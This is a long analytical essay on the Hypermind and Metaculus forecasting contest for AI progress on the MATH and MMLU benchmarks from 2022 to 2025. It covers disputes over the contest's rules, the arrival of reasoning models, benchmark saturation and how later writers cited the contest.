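where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $L$ is the model's error in predicting text and $c$ is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. Using models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on a body of computer code. Before training ended, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Those predictions were accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

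Hypermind's forecasters could not have used this method, because it requires a lab's own small models. It also works best for quantities that change smoothly. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave no comparable forecast for MMLU.

### How OpenAI reached 69.6% on MATH

The MATH record also came from GPT-4. On 31 May 2023, a month before the deadline, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) announced a new state of the art. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), cited here in its later conference version, gives the details.

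The team began with the base version of GPT-4, whose training data already included problems from the MATH training set, and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. To teach the model to put each step on its own line, the team had it write solutions to MATH training problems and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. The resulting model produced 1,860 solutions for each test problem.

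The team wanted to find the best way to choose among so many solutions, so it compared voting with two verifiers, which are models trained to judge whether a solution is correct.

| Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Verifier trained on individual steps | 78.2% |

To train the step-by-step verifier, people labeled 800,000 steps in the model's solutions as correct, incorrect or unclear. The verifier learned to estimate the probability that each step was right, and its score for a whole solution was the product of those probabilities. A five-step solution scores 0.90 if every step gets 98%, but only 0.28 if one of the steps gets 30%.

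This can work when voting fails, because a verifier that detects a model's usual mistake can still select one of the few correct solutions.

Steinhardt used the 69.6% from majority voting as the official result. This figure is less certain than the earlier MATH records, because Lightman and colleagues tested on only 500 of the 5,000 test problems. The standard error is about 2 points, so a score on the full test set could easily have been 67% or 72%.

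The score also overstates how well the model could handle new competition problems. On 84 recent questions from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, it got only 32.8% with majority voting. One reason is that MATH contains many easier problems, including some from the AMC 8. Another may be that older problems, or close variants of them, appear more often in GPT-4's training data. The two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

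### Where the gain came from

In August 2023, Steinhardt compared his reasons for the MATH forecast with what OpenAI had done. He estimated how much each difference between Minerva and the new system contributed.

| Difference from Minerva | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own correct solutions | +8 points |
| A larger model | +5 points |
| A better balance between model size and training text | +4 points |
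| More training text overall | +2 points |
| Less additional mathematical training | −1 point |

These add up to 18 points, while the record had risen by 19.3. The larger number of votes may explain the rest. Google had used 64 solutions per problem for its largest model, and voting over many more would probably have added about a point and a half to Minerva's score.

Steinhardt had foreseen most of the items on this list, and he rated his reasoning "good but not great". He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text, so his estimate for size was too low. He had also assumed that each new system would be at least as good as Minerva in every respect, but OpenAI's model was given only 1.5 billion tokens of additional mathematical training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. Finally, he had expected better prompts to improve chain-of-thought reasoning, whereas OpenAI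 trained the model on its own successful reasoning.

The individual numbers are less certain than the list. Eleven of the 18 points depend on GPT-4's size and training data, which OpenAI kept secret. The 8 points for training on correct solutions come from other researchers' work on GSM8k, where a similar technique raised a different model's score from 74% to 82%. Lightman and colleagues used that step only to get the format they wanted.

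Some evidence suggests that the model itself accounts for more of the improvement. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists a MATH score of 50.4% for GPT-4 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and one answer per problem. The largest Minerva had scored 33.6%, also with one answer per problem, so GPT-4 was almost 17 points ahead without the extra training that OpenAI's mathematics team gave it. Gains on single answers don't carry over fully to voting, but this gain makes 8 points seem high as an estimate of the effect of one formatting step.

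### The excluded 78.2%

Lightman and colleagues wanted more problems to train their step-by-step verifier, so they took 4,500 from the MATH test set and kept the other 500 for testing. Steinhardt excluded their score of 78.2% because the contest's rules prohibited training on the test set.

The verifier had not trained on any of the 500 problems used for scoring, so 78.2% is a fair estimate of how well the system could solve unseen MATH problems. But it had trained on 12,000 other problems, when the rules allowed only 7,500. Counting the score would have been unfair to labs that had not trained on test problems. Steinhardt was right to exclude it given the wording of the rules, though forecasters who cared about what AI could do should have paid attention to the higher score.

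Whether the 69.6% score satisfied the same rule is less certain. It did if the "MATH training problems" the model was trained on were the original 7,500. If they included any of the 4,500 problems the team had moved, majority voting also depended on the test set, and the score should not have counted.

Without it, the record would have been much lower. The best earlier score that Zhou and colleagues list is 53.9%, which another team achieved on the full test set with GPT-4 and a prompting method that gives the model its earlier answers as hints.

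| Score taken as the result | Steinhardt's error (73%) | Hypermind's error (64.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 53.9% | 19.1 points too high | 10.2 points too high |
| 69.6% | 3.4 points too high | 5.5 points too low |
| 78.2% | 5.2 points too low | 14.1 points too low |

Steinhardt acknowledged that it was "a bit sketchy" for him to both make and resolve the forecast. Excluding the 78.2% hardly affected how his forecast did, since that score was also well inside his range, but including it would have made Hypermind's error much larger. Accepting the 69.6% mattered more for him, because a result of 53.9% would have been below his 10th percentile of 55%.

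### Calculators and code

The other dispute, which began after the deadline, was about scores from models that could run code. In August 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported 84.3% on MATH with GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could write a program, run it and read the output. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such scores should count in June 2024 and June 2025.

| System | MATH score |
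|---|---|
| GPT-4 without code | 42.2% |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7% |
| The same, told to check its answer with code | 73.5% |
| The same, with a weighted vote among 16 solutions | 84.3% |

Code helps with more than arithmetic. For example, to count the positive integers $n$ below 1,000 that make $n^2 + 1$ divisible by 5, a person has to notice that only the remainder of $n$ after division by 5 matters, and that remainders of 2 and 3 work, which gives 400 numbers. A program can test all 999 numbers without using that idea.

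Zhou and colleagues also told the model to verify its answer by writing more code, and to try again if the check failed. When it checked its answers in words instead, it scored 69.3%, no better than without checking. Running code gives the model new information, whereas a check in words may repeat the original mistake. In the final vote, answers that had passed the check counted for more than uncertain or failed ones. In a sample of the model's solutions, about 96% of those that passed were right.

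The gain varied by subject. With all the additions, the system scored 94.1% on number theory, where trying many cases often works, but only 64.9% on geometry.

The contributor to MATH's human comparison who objected to calculators also said that people had settled the matter in early 2022. The ruling was in a comment on a different Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which Barnett had opened in December 2021. Another reader replied that the text of the Metaculus question copied from Hypermind did not exclude code. This point seems stronger, because a 2022 comment on a separate question could not change the rules for people who had made their forecasts in 2021.

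Readers also disagreed about what counts as a tool. One argued that a calculator runs on the same kind of hardware as the model, and that a language model could in theory contain a calculator. The contributor answered that exams which ban calculators don't ban mental arithmetic, and that the same distinction applies to AI. He would have allowed calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

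Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast suggests that he thought the rules allowed calculators. He estimated that calculation errors lowered Minerva's MATH score by about 15 points, and he listed calculators among the ways to improve. He gave about a 50% chance that somebody would try one if at least one industry lab published a paper on mathematics that year. He probably wouldn't have included this in a forecast of the official score if he thought calculators would disqualify a result. Whether the rules allowed them didn't matter in June 2023, because the record came from a system that didn't run code.

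### Who forecast best

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd first, slightly ahead of himself. He put the AI experts third, the superforecasters from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament fourth, and Hypermind last.

The results on MATH are weak evidence for ranking the forecasters. The median forecasts from Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind missed by 3 to 6 points, and the result had a standard error of 2 points. Steinhardt thought Hypermind had the best MATH forecast of the three, because its range was the narrowest and still contained the result. His own 80% range, from 55% to 90%, covered about 70% of the possible scores above the existing record.

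Hypermind came last because of MMLU. Its July median was 13.9 points too low, compared with 4.4 for Steinhardt's, and the result was far outside its final range. Its forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MMLU for the second year in a row.

One participant thought Hypermind's page was partly to blame because it showed the current record, which may have led uninformed forecasters to stay close to that number. But Metaculus also displayed the 67.5% record. Its question text added that this result had been "significantly outside forecasters' prediction intervals", so anyone who read it was warned not to stay too close to the record.

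The same participant asked whether the Hypermind crowd included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated. Steinhardt's review doesn't settle this, but it is possible to estimate how many there would have to be. Suppose that everyone who did update agreed with Steinhardt, who gave an 18% chance to an MMLU score below 74%, and that all the old forecasts were below that. For the median of the combined forecast to fall to 74%, the share of old forecasts $s$ must satisfy

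$$s + 0.18(1 - s) = 0.5,$$

which gives about 39%. Hypermind's median was lower still. If a similar share of the MATH forecasts had been a year old, a large part of the combined curve would have been below the 50.3% that Minerva had already reached. That is hard to reconcile with Steinhardt's description of the curve as narrow. Some old forecasts may have remained, but they probably don't explain most of the error.

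Steinhardt was right to compare his forecast with the Metaculus forecast from the same day. When Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* closed, the crowd's median was 86.6%, almost exactly the result, but GPT-4's score was presumably public by then, so the match is little evidence of forecasting skill.

Steinhardt called himself and Metaculus "well-calibrated", meaning that results fall inside their ranges about as often as they should. Even with the right dates, two questions are very little evidence for this. The MATH result was at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so both landed in the middle half of his distributions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see that a quarter of the time, and one whose ranges were much too wide would see it more often.

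The two results were also closely connected, because both came from GPT-4. In early March 2023, before its release, the best MMLU score in OpenAI's comparison was 75.2%, less than 3 points from Hypermind's median and almost 7 from Steinhardt's. GPT-4 was released three and a half months before the deadline, and its MMLU score made Hypermind's forecast much less accurate than Steinhardt's.

The participant who had skipped an MMLU question after seeing GPT-4's results early discussed the decision with other readers. One of them argued that prediction markets should welcome inside information because it makes forecasts more accurate. The participant replied that employees and testers have a duty to the company that trusted them with the information. As long as people respect that duty, public forecasts of AI progress will leave out some of the most useful evidence.

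### Steinhardt's revised view of experts

In 2022, Steinhardt believed that machine learning researchers were even more wrong than the Hypermind crowd. A year later, he thought experts had done quite well, and better than generalists. To explain the change, he suggested that experts who choose to register forecasts are probably better at forecasting than those who don't, and probably also put in more effort. His earlier impression came from casual hallway conversations, while the new data were formal numerical forecasts with some money attached. He became somewhat more optimistic that experts could forecast well with a little training and the right incentives.

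Effort is a plausible explanation, and Steinhardt's case fits it. The optimism of the 2021 crowd had surprised him, and after an hour of structured work with his group he produced a reasonable forecast. But he had also just learned that he and nearly everyone else had underestimated progress, and he raised his numbers partly for that reason. An expert who forecast in July 2022 had information that nobody had in August 2021, so comparing the two years can't separate the benefits of effort from those of hindsight.

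The ranking is another reason for caution about expertise. Metaculus was open to the public, and its crowd did at least as well as Steinhardt, a professor who had helped create both benchmarks. Many of its forecasters may have followed AI closely, but nobody had selected them for that. The gap between Metaculus and Hypermind, both crowds of volunteers, was larger than the gap between Metaculus and Steinhardt.

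In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecasts for June 2024 were 83% on MATH and 88% on MMLU, and for June 2025 they were 88% and 93%. In 2021, the Hypermind crowd had forecast 31% and 52% on MATH for those dates. Steinhardt found the 93% forecast for MMLU especially interesting because it implied that a single model would match specialists on written exams across a wide range of subjects. By 2 August 2023, after GPT-4's results were known, the Metaculus medians for June 2024 had risen to 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU.

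## June 2024 and June 2025: the last two results and the full record

In his August 2023 review, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt looked forward to another round of results a year later. Neither he nor Hypermind appears to have published results for 2024 or 2025. Metaculus closed its copy of the MMLU question on 29 June 2025 but had not resolved it as of that November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers similar questions from a 2022 tournament but does not state the scores. The last two results are therefore reconstructions based on the contest's rules and the scores that labs reported.

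On the most natural reading of the resolution rules, the MATH record was about 90% in June 2024 and 98% in June 2025. The crowd had forecast 31% and 52%. The MMLU record was about 90% in June 2024 and 93% in June 2025.

### June 2024

The best MMLU score came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic added to the *Claude 3 Model Card* on 20 June 2024, ten days before the deadline. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* lists scores of 88.7% with five solved examples and no written reasoning, 88.3% with written reasoning and no examples, and 90.4% with both.

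The contest's rules allowed all three methods, so 90.4% is the score to use. But GPT-4's 86.4% from the year before came from the first method, and by that method the gain was only 2.3 points. Anthropic did not report an MMLU score with majority voting, which might have been slightly higher. It did report one for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where voting among 32 answers, together with five examples, raised the model's score from 59.4% to 67.2%.

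The MATH record is harder to determine. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-4o had the best score at 76.6%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 71.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 67.7%. But Cowen (2024) put the score "at 90%" in a blog post of 24 June, *AI trends relative to AI predictions*.

Both can be right, because Anthropic's table covers general-purpose models that gave one answer per problem. The higher score is almost certainly the 91.1% that Google reported in May 2024 for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialized in mathematics. For that score, the model generated 256 solutions per problem, and a learned scorer chose among them. With one solution per problem, it scored 80.6%.

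The same confusion had come up six months earlier. In *Gemini* (2023), Google reported 53.2% on MATH for Gemini Ultra and said that the model outperformed all its competitors. OpenAI had already reached 69.6% that May, but it had given its model extra mathematical training and taken a vote among 1,860 solutions. Anyone following the standard chatbot comparisons would have thought the record was much lower than it was.

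Google's 91.1% probably met the contest's rules, which set no limit on the number of solutions and did not prohibit learned scorers. Steinhardt had excluded OpenAI's 78.2% in 2023 because its verifier had trained on test problems, so a verifier that hadn't should have been acceptable. Outsiders can't check what Google's scorer had trained on. If Steinhardt had rejected the score, the record would have been 80.6%, or 84.3% if he accepted the 2023 result from GPT-4 with code. Even GPT-4o's 76.6% was more than 45 points above the crowd's forecast.

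### June 2025

OpenAI had the best scores a year later. Its public table of benchmark results, *simple-evals*, lists 98.2% on MATH for o4-mini and 93.3% on MMLU for o3, a larger model. Both models ran at their highest effort setting without tools, so the argument about calculators and code does not affect these scores.

Both models were released in time. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) discussed their results on another mathematics benchmark by 22 April. OpenAI may have added some of the scores to its table later, but this would hardly matter, because an older model, o3-mini, scored 97.9% on MATH, and another, o1, scored 91.8% on MMLU.

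The MATH score also comes from only part of the test set, which makes it less precise. From o1 onward, OpenAI tested its models on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had kept for testing in 2023. Steinhardt accepted a score on those problems that year, so he would presumably have accepted this one. A score of 98.2% means about nine wrong answers, with a standard error of 0.6 points, so the score on the full test set would probably have been between 97% and 99%.

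The more serious doubt is whether OpenAI trained its later models on the other 4,500 test problems, which Lightman and colleagues had also trained on. OpenAI has not said. If it did, 98.2% would still fairly measure how well the model solved unseen problems, but the score would not comply with the rule against training on the test set. On the strictest reading of that rule, the record could then be as low as the roughly 90% from 2024.

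A separate Metaculus question helps check the size of these numbers. In December 2021, Barnett asked what the best MATH score would be before 2025, and Metaculus settled the question at 94.8%, the score OpenAI announced for o1 in September 2024. That score is between the reconstructed results for June 2024 and June 2025, and it shows that Metaculus was willing to accept a score from this family of models. It doesn't remove the doubt about OpenAI's training data, which also applies to o1.

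### The whole record

The results for the first two dates come from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* and his follow-up review. Each error is the result minus the 2021 crowd's median forecast.

| Benchmark and date | 2021 crowd | Metaculus, July 2022 | Result | 2021 crowd's error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | about 74% | 69.6% | +49 |
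| MATH, June 2024 | 31% | 83% | about 90% (77% to 91%) | about +59 |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | 88% | about 98% (90% to 98%) | about +46 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 63.4% | about 82% | 86.4% | +23.0 |
| MMLU, June 2024 | on a chart only | 88% | 90.4% | |
| MMLU, June 2025 | on a chart only | 93% | 93.3% | |

The ranges in brackets are for stricter readings of the rules. For MMLU, the crowd expected a gain of about 6 points between June 2022 and June 2023. If it expected the same gain in each of the next two years, its forecasts were about 70% for 2024 and 76% for 2025. GPT-4 had passed both scores by March 2023. In August 2024, *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* charted the 2024 forecasts against the results and found the forecasts far too low for both MATH and MMLU.

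In percentage points, the crowd's error on MATH was largest in 2024 and then shrank, but only because scores can't go above 100%. The share of problems that the best system failed to solve gives a clearer picture. For 2022, the crowd expected this share to be about 87% and it was 50%, so the forecast was 1.8 times the actual share. The ratio was about 7 for 2024 (69% against 10%) and about 27 for 2025 (48% against 1.8%). The 2025 ratio is sensitive to small changes in the score, but it would still be 16 if the best system had scored 97%.

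Another way to measure the miss is to ask how early the record reached each forecast level.

| Forecast | When the record reached it | How early |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 12.7% by June 2022 | 30 June 2022 | on the day |
| MATH, 21% by June 2023 | 30 June 2022 | 12 months |
| MATH, 31% by June 2024 | 30 June 2022 | 24 months |
| MATH, 52% by June 2025 | 31 May 2023 at the latest | at least 25 months |
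| MMLU, 57.1% by June 2022 | December 2021 | 6 months |
| MMLU, 63.4% by June 2023 | March 2022 | 15 months |

On a single day in June 2022, Minerva reached the first three forecast levels for MATH and missed the fourth by 1.7 points. The fourth was the forecast of 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt had found so bold in 2021. On most readings of the rules, the record also passed 80% by June 2024, although he had found it hard to believe that this would happen even by 2028.

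By 2025, even small models had reached the level the crowd had expected of the best model. OpenAI lists a MATH score of 51.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. The smallest Minerva model, about the same size, had scored 14.1% when it generated one solution per problem.

The Metaculus forecasts from July 2022 were much better. The MMLU record was then 67.5%, and the median forecaster expected it to rise by more than 25 points in three years. That forecast was off by 0.3 points. On MATH, the Metaculus forecasts were about 7 points too low for 2024 and 10 points too low for 2025. These forecasters already knew about Minerva, so their success is not evidence that they would have beaten the Hypermind crowd in August 2021. But they still had to predict progress after Minerva, and they avoided the crowd's mistake of expecting slow, steady growth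 from a low starting point.

Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH in June 2024, also from 2022, had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. The result was within his range, but he too had somewhat underestimated progress.

In June 2022, the best score on the video benchmark was slightly above the forecast, but by August 2024 *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* found the results on both vision benchmarks, video recognition and robustness, somewhat below the forecast. The crowd had underestimated progress in language models in particular, rather than in every kind of AI, perhaps because so much money and research went into language models after 2021.

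### How reasoning models nearly finished MATH

Before September 2024, high scores on MATH depended on generating hundreds of solutions and choosing one. OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed it scored higher with a single solution, because they had learned to work through a problem at length before answering.

A reasoning model starts out as an ordinary language model. Its developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and the training makes successful behavior more likely. OpenAI has not published its full method, but a typical version begins with the model writing several solutions, perhaps eight, to a problem with a known answer. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, in the direction

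$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is a solution, $p_\theta(s_i)$ is the probability that the model writes it, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for the problem. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction of change that would make the solution more likely.

Suppose two of the eight solutions are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has a weight of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has a weight of −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time.

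Competition mathematics suits this method well. The short final answers that made MATH easy to mark also make it easy to reward a model automatically. Unlike the step-by-step verifier of 2023, a program that compares final answers needs no human labels, so it can give as many rewards as the developers' computing power allows.

The training also teaches habits that a model is less likely to pick up from reading. Published solutions usually leave out the failed attempts, so a model that only learns to imitate them gets little practice at noticing when it has gone wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards any working that ends in the right answer, including working that tries a small case, checks a result by a second method or abandons an approach.

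Suppose a solution has 40 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is then about 30%. If it also notices and fixes 80% of its mistakes, only 0.6% of steps remain wrong, and that chance rises to 79%. Correction can also help where voting fails. In the dice problem, a model that goes back and lists all 36 rolls can find the ones it left out.

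OpenAI's results show how much more this helped on MATH than on MMLU. The last column is for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Reasoning model? | MATH | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | No | 75.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 87.1% | 90.8% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 97.9% | 86.9% | 13.8% |
| o3, high effort | Yes | 98.1% | 93.3% | 48.6% |

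The most informative row is the one for o3-mini. It got very few of the SimpleQA questions right, so it apparently knew far fewer facts than the other models, and its MMLU score was below GPT-4o's. On MATH it was almost perfect. A model can work out the answer to a competition problem from a modest stock of school mathematics, but no amount of thinking will tell it which drug treats a disease it knows nothing about. GPT-4.5 shows that MATH scores could also rise without this kind of training, though not as far. (GPT-4o's MATH score is for the older test set and the others are for MATH-500, but this accounts for little of a 20-point gap.)

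More thinking also raised the scores of a single model. On MATH, o4-mini scored 96.2% at low effort, 97.5% at medium and 98.2% at high. The two-point gain from low to high effort eliminated about half of the errors.

The gains from longer reasoning may have limits. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) compared the length of models' answers with their accuracy on much harder questions. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling in length up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. They concluded that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. The decline may also have a simpler cause, since models probably write the most on the questions that are hardest for them.

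Models can score well on a public benchmark by memorizing its answers. The best evidence that the improvement was real comes from newer or unpublished problems. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google compared its models on the 2025 AIME, one of the contests that supplied the harder problems in MATH. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored 88.0%. On HiddenMath-Hard, a set of problems that Google has never published, they scored 44.3% and 80.5%. Memorizing MATH problems would not have produced gains that large on either test.

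Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted different curves to past progress on four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted later data. Three of the measures, including an index of mathematics benchmarks, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models. This helps explain why even the Metaculus forecasts for MATH were too low. In July 2022, the forecasters had no reason to expect that a new training method would arrive two years later and remove most of the remaining errors.

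### Why MMLU scores stop short of 100%

Progress on MMLU slowed as scores rose above 90%, partly because some questions are faulty. Some have the wrong answer marked as correct, some have two defensible answers, and some depend on a missing diagram or passage. Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample in 2024 and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error.

Answers can also go out of date. An old astronomy quiz might list Jupiter as the planet with the most known moons. Astronomers have since found many more around Saturn, so a well-informed model will choose Saturn and be marked wrong.

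If a share $e$ of the questions is faulty, and a model that knows the subject perfectly still picks the marked answer on a share $a$ of those, its score will be

$$1 - e + ea.$$

With $e$ at 6.5%, such a model would score 93.5% if it never picked the marked answer on the faulty questions, 95.1% if it did so a quarter of the time, and 96.8% if it did so half the time. o3's 93.3% was therefore within a few points of the highest score possible without memorizing wrong answers, and may have been almost exactly at that limit. A model that scored 99% would probably have learned some of the wrong answers from its training data.

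Developers can raise a score this way without meaning to. In *Gemini*, Google reported how training data affected scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. A hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the benchmark's training questions raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, above the 92.3% Google measured for GPT-4. Those steps presumably did little for the model's general ability. The contest's rule against training on MMLU data was meant to prevent such gains, but nobody outside a lab can check whether its models comply.

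The wording of the prompt matters too. The three methods that Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores up to 2.1 points apart, while the record rose by only 2.9 points over the following year. In June 2024, Anthropic copied a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o from OpenAI's table, but OpenAI later listed 87.2% for the May version of that model. Differences this small meant little when the best models scored 50% or 60%, but they are as large as the differences between leading models that score above 90%.

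### What the two benchmarks are for in 2026

Both benchmarks are saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. OpenAI's last three reasoning models scored 97.9%, 98.1% and 98.2% on MATH-500, a difference of one or two problems. In the same table, OpenAI marked two other tests as saturated, though o3 scored only 92.0% and 89.8% on them.

Labs had largely stopped using MATH and MMLU to compare their best models by the time the contest ended. The main comparisons in *Gemini 2.5* leave out both. For mathematics, they use the 2025 AIME, on which seven leading models scored between 70.5% and 92.7%. In place of MMLU, they use a multilingual version of it, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.2%. In July 2025, OpenAI stopped adding new models to its table and said it would maintain its code only for three newer benchmarks.

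The two tests can still be useful for comparing small models. In OpenAI's table, the smallest version of GPT-4.1 scored 62.3% on MATH and the next smallest scored 81.4%, a difference far too large to be noise. The tests also provide a long record of progress, with scores for language models going back to GPT-2.

Researchers have had to write harder questions to test the strongest models. In January 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI cited MMLU as an example of a benchmark that could no longer measure the best systems. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was first author of the papers that introduced MATH and MMLU. The two organizations' replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Its prize fund was $500,000, and each of the 50 best questions earned $5,000, as much as the Berkeley contest paid for four years of forecasts on one benchmark.

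The organizers tested every proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, so the low early scores were partly due to how they chose the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, while its later model GPT-5 reached 25.3%. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google reported that Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering, had gone from 7.95% in December 2024 to 32.4% in June 2025. The second score used extra computing power. The organizers expected the exam to get easier for models, which had quickly gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks.

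## 2023 to 2026: what commentators made of the contest and how later forecasts compare

In a 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper argued that language models had surprised nearly everyone, including skilled forecasters and machine learning researchers, and that more surprises were coming. The essay begins with the Hypermind results, then turns to surveys of researchers and remarks by well-known scientists.

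The contest is the strongest part of Cotra and Piper's evidence, because forecasters gave numbers in advance and anyone could compare them with published scores. But it is direct evidence about only 60 to 70 self-selected people. Cotra and Piper call them superforecasters, which matters to their argument because if the world's best forecasters had missed this badly, nobody else would have been likely to do better. An open contest with small prizes can't support that conclusion.

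### The surveys and the $1 billion training run

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander went through Katja Grace's surveys milestone by milestone. In 2016, Grace had asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to do 32 things, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. The researchers placed six milestones too early and six too late. The forecasts from her 2022 survey were much worse. By the time Alexander wrote, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date.

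The count of nine to zero makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because no milestone could yet be late in 2023. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for beating people at the video game Angry Birds. Better evidence of error is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such cases among 32 milestones. At least three of the nine, including winning at poker, had happened before Grace sent out the survey.

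Alexander suspected that researchers partly answered with whatever delay sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. Someone who always says that a good history essay is seven years away would have been exactly right in 2016 and far too slow in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, so this habit seems to explain part of the answers. If so, the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck.

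The remarks by scientists are weaker evidence, because nobody was counting the researchers who had expected the progress. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had thought anything like a human mind would take hundreds of years, said that the progress "completely caught me off guard". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised.

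Cotra's most specific prediction was that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025 and lead to another leap in capability. Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million.

It is still unclear whether any run cost that much by then. The AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), is that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group stressed that its uncertainty was very wide and gave no costs. The tournament forecasts look too low in any case. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and $180 million is about 0.6% of that.

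The surprises Cotra predicted came, though perhaps for a different reason than she expected. AI improved during 2025, and the AI Futures Project guesses that it did so without a much larger single training run. Reinforcement learning contributed a lot to that year's near-perfect MATH scores.

### How later writers cited the contest

In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt called the participants forecasters. Later writers made them sound more qualified. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, described them as "experienced professional forecasters", and Cowen wrote in 2024 that "researchers" had predicted 12% on MATH. Cowen's wording presents the contest as evidence about machine learning researchers, but nobody had collected their forecasts.

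Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, was more careful about this. He knew of no precise evaluation of researchers' own forecasts and offered the contest as an example of other people making similar mistakes. He also wrote that the 2022 results were well above the forecasts for 2024. That is true of MATH but probably not of MMLU, where the 2022 score was only 4 points above the forecast for 2023.

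Bowman explained such misses by saying that developers can predict how much better a larger model will be at continuing text, but not which skills it will gain, so a lab that trains one is "buying a mystery box". Larger models improve steadily on some of BIG-Bench's more than 200 tasks and suddenly on others, and on some they don't improve or even get worse.

This is a good reason to expect large errors on any single benchmark, but not to expect forecasts to be too low, since a forecaster who assumes steady progress will guess too high if scores stay flat. It also doesn't fit MATH very well, where most of Minerva's gain came from extra mathematical training and voting.

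In 2025, one commentator compared the crowd's forecast of 52% with a result above 97% and drew a much broader conclusion. Reliable forecasting, on this view, needs either a model of what is driving events or a good reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Nothing in the past resembles the development of superintelligence, so people who extrapolate from past cases will be badly wrong. (The commentator also thought that MATH-500 contained only the hardest problems, but it includes all five difficulty levels.)

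Another forecaster replied that benchmarks do have a reference class, because there are enough of them to estimate how long a new one usually takes to reach 50% or to saturate. The commentator agreed that this would hold for a while, but expected trends to break upward more often than downward once AI began to speed up its own development.

The reply is convincing for the contest. Forecasters in 2021 had LAMBADA, GLUE and SuperGLUE as past cases, and whether history is any guide to superintelligence matters little to a ten-month forecast of a test score.

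Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, raises a related problem that is harder to dismiss. Updating on evidence works only if the truth is among the possibilities a forecaster has considered, and Sempere suspects that with AI it often isn't. In 2021, someone who had never imagined a huge model trained on carefully cleaned mathematical web pages could hardly have given it a sensible probability. Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem, because they only reward forecasters for being honest about the possibilities they have thought of.

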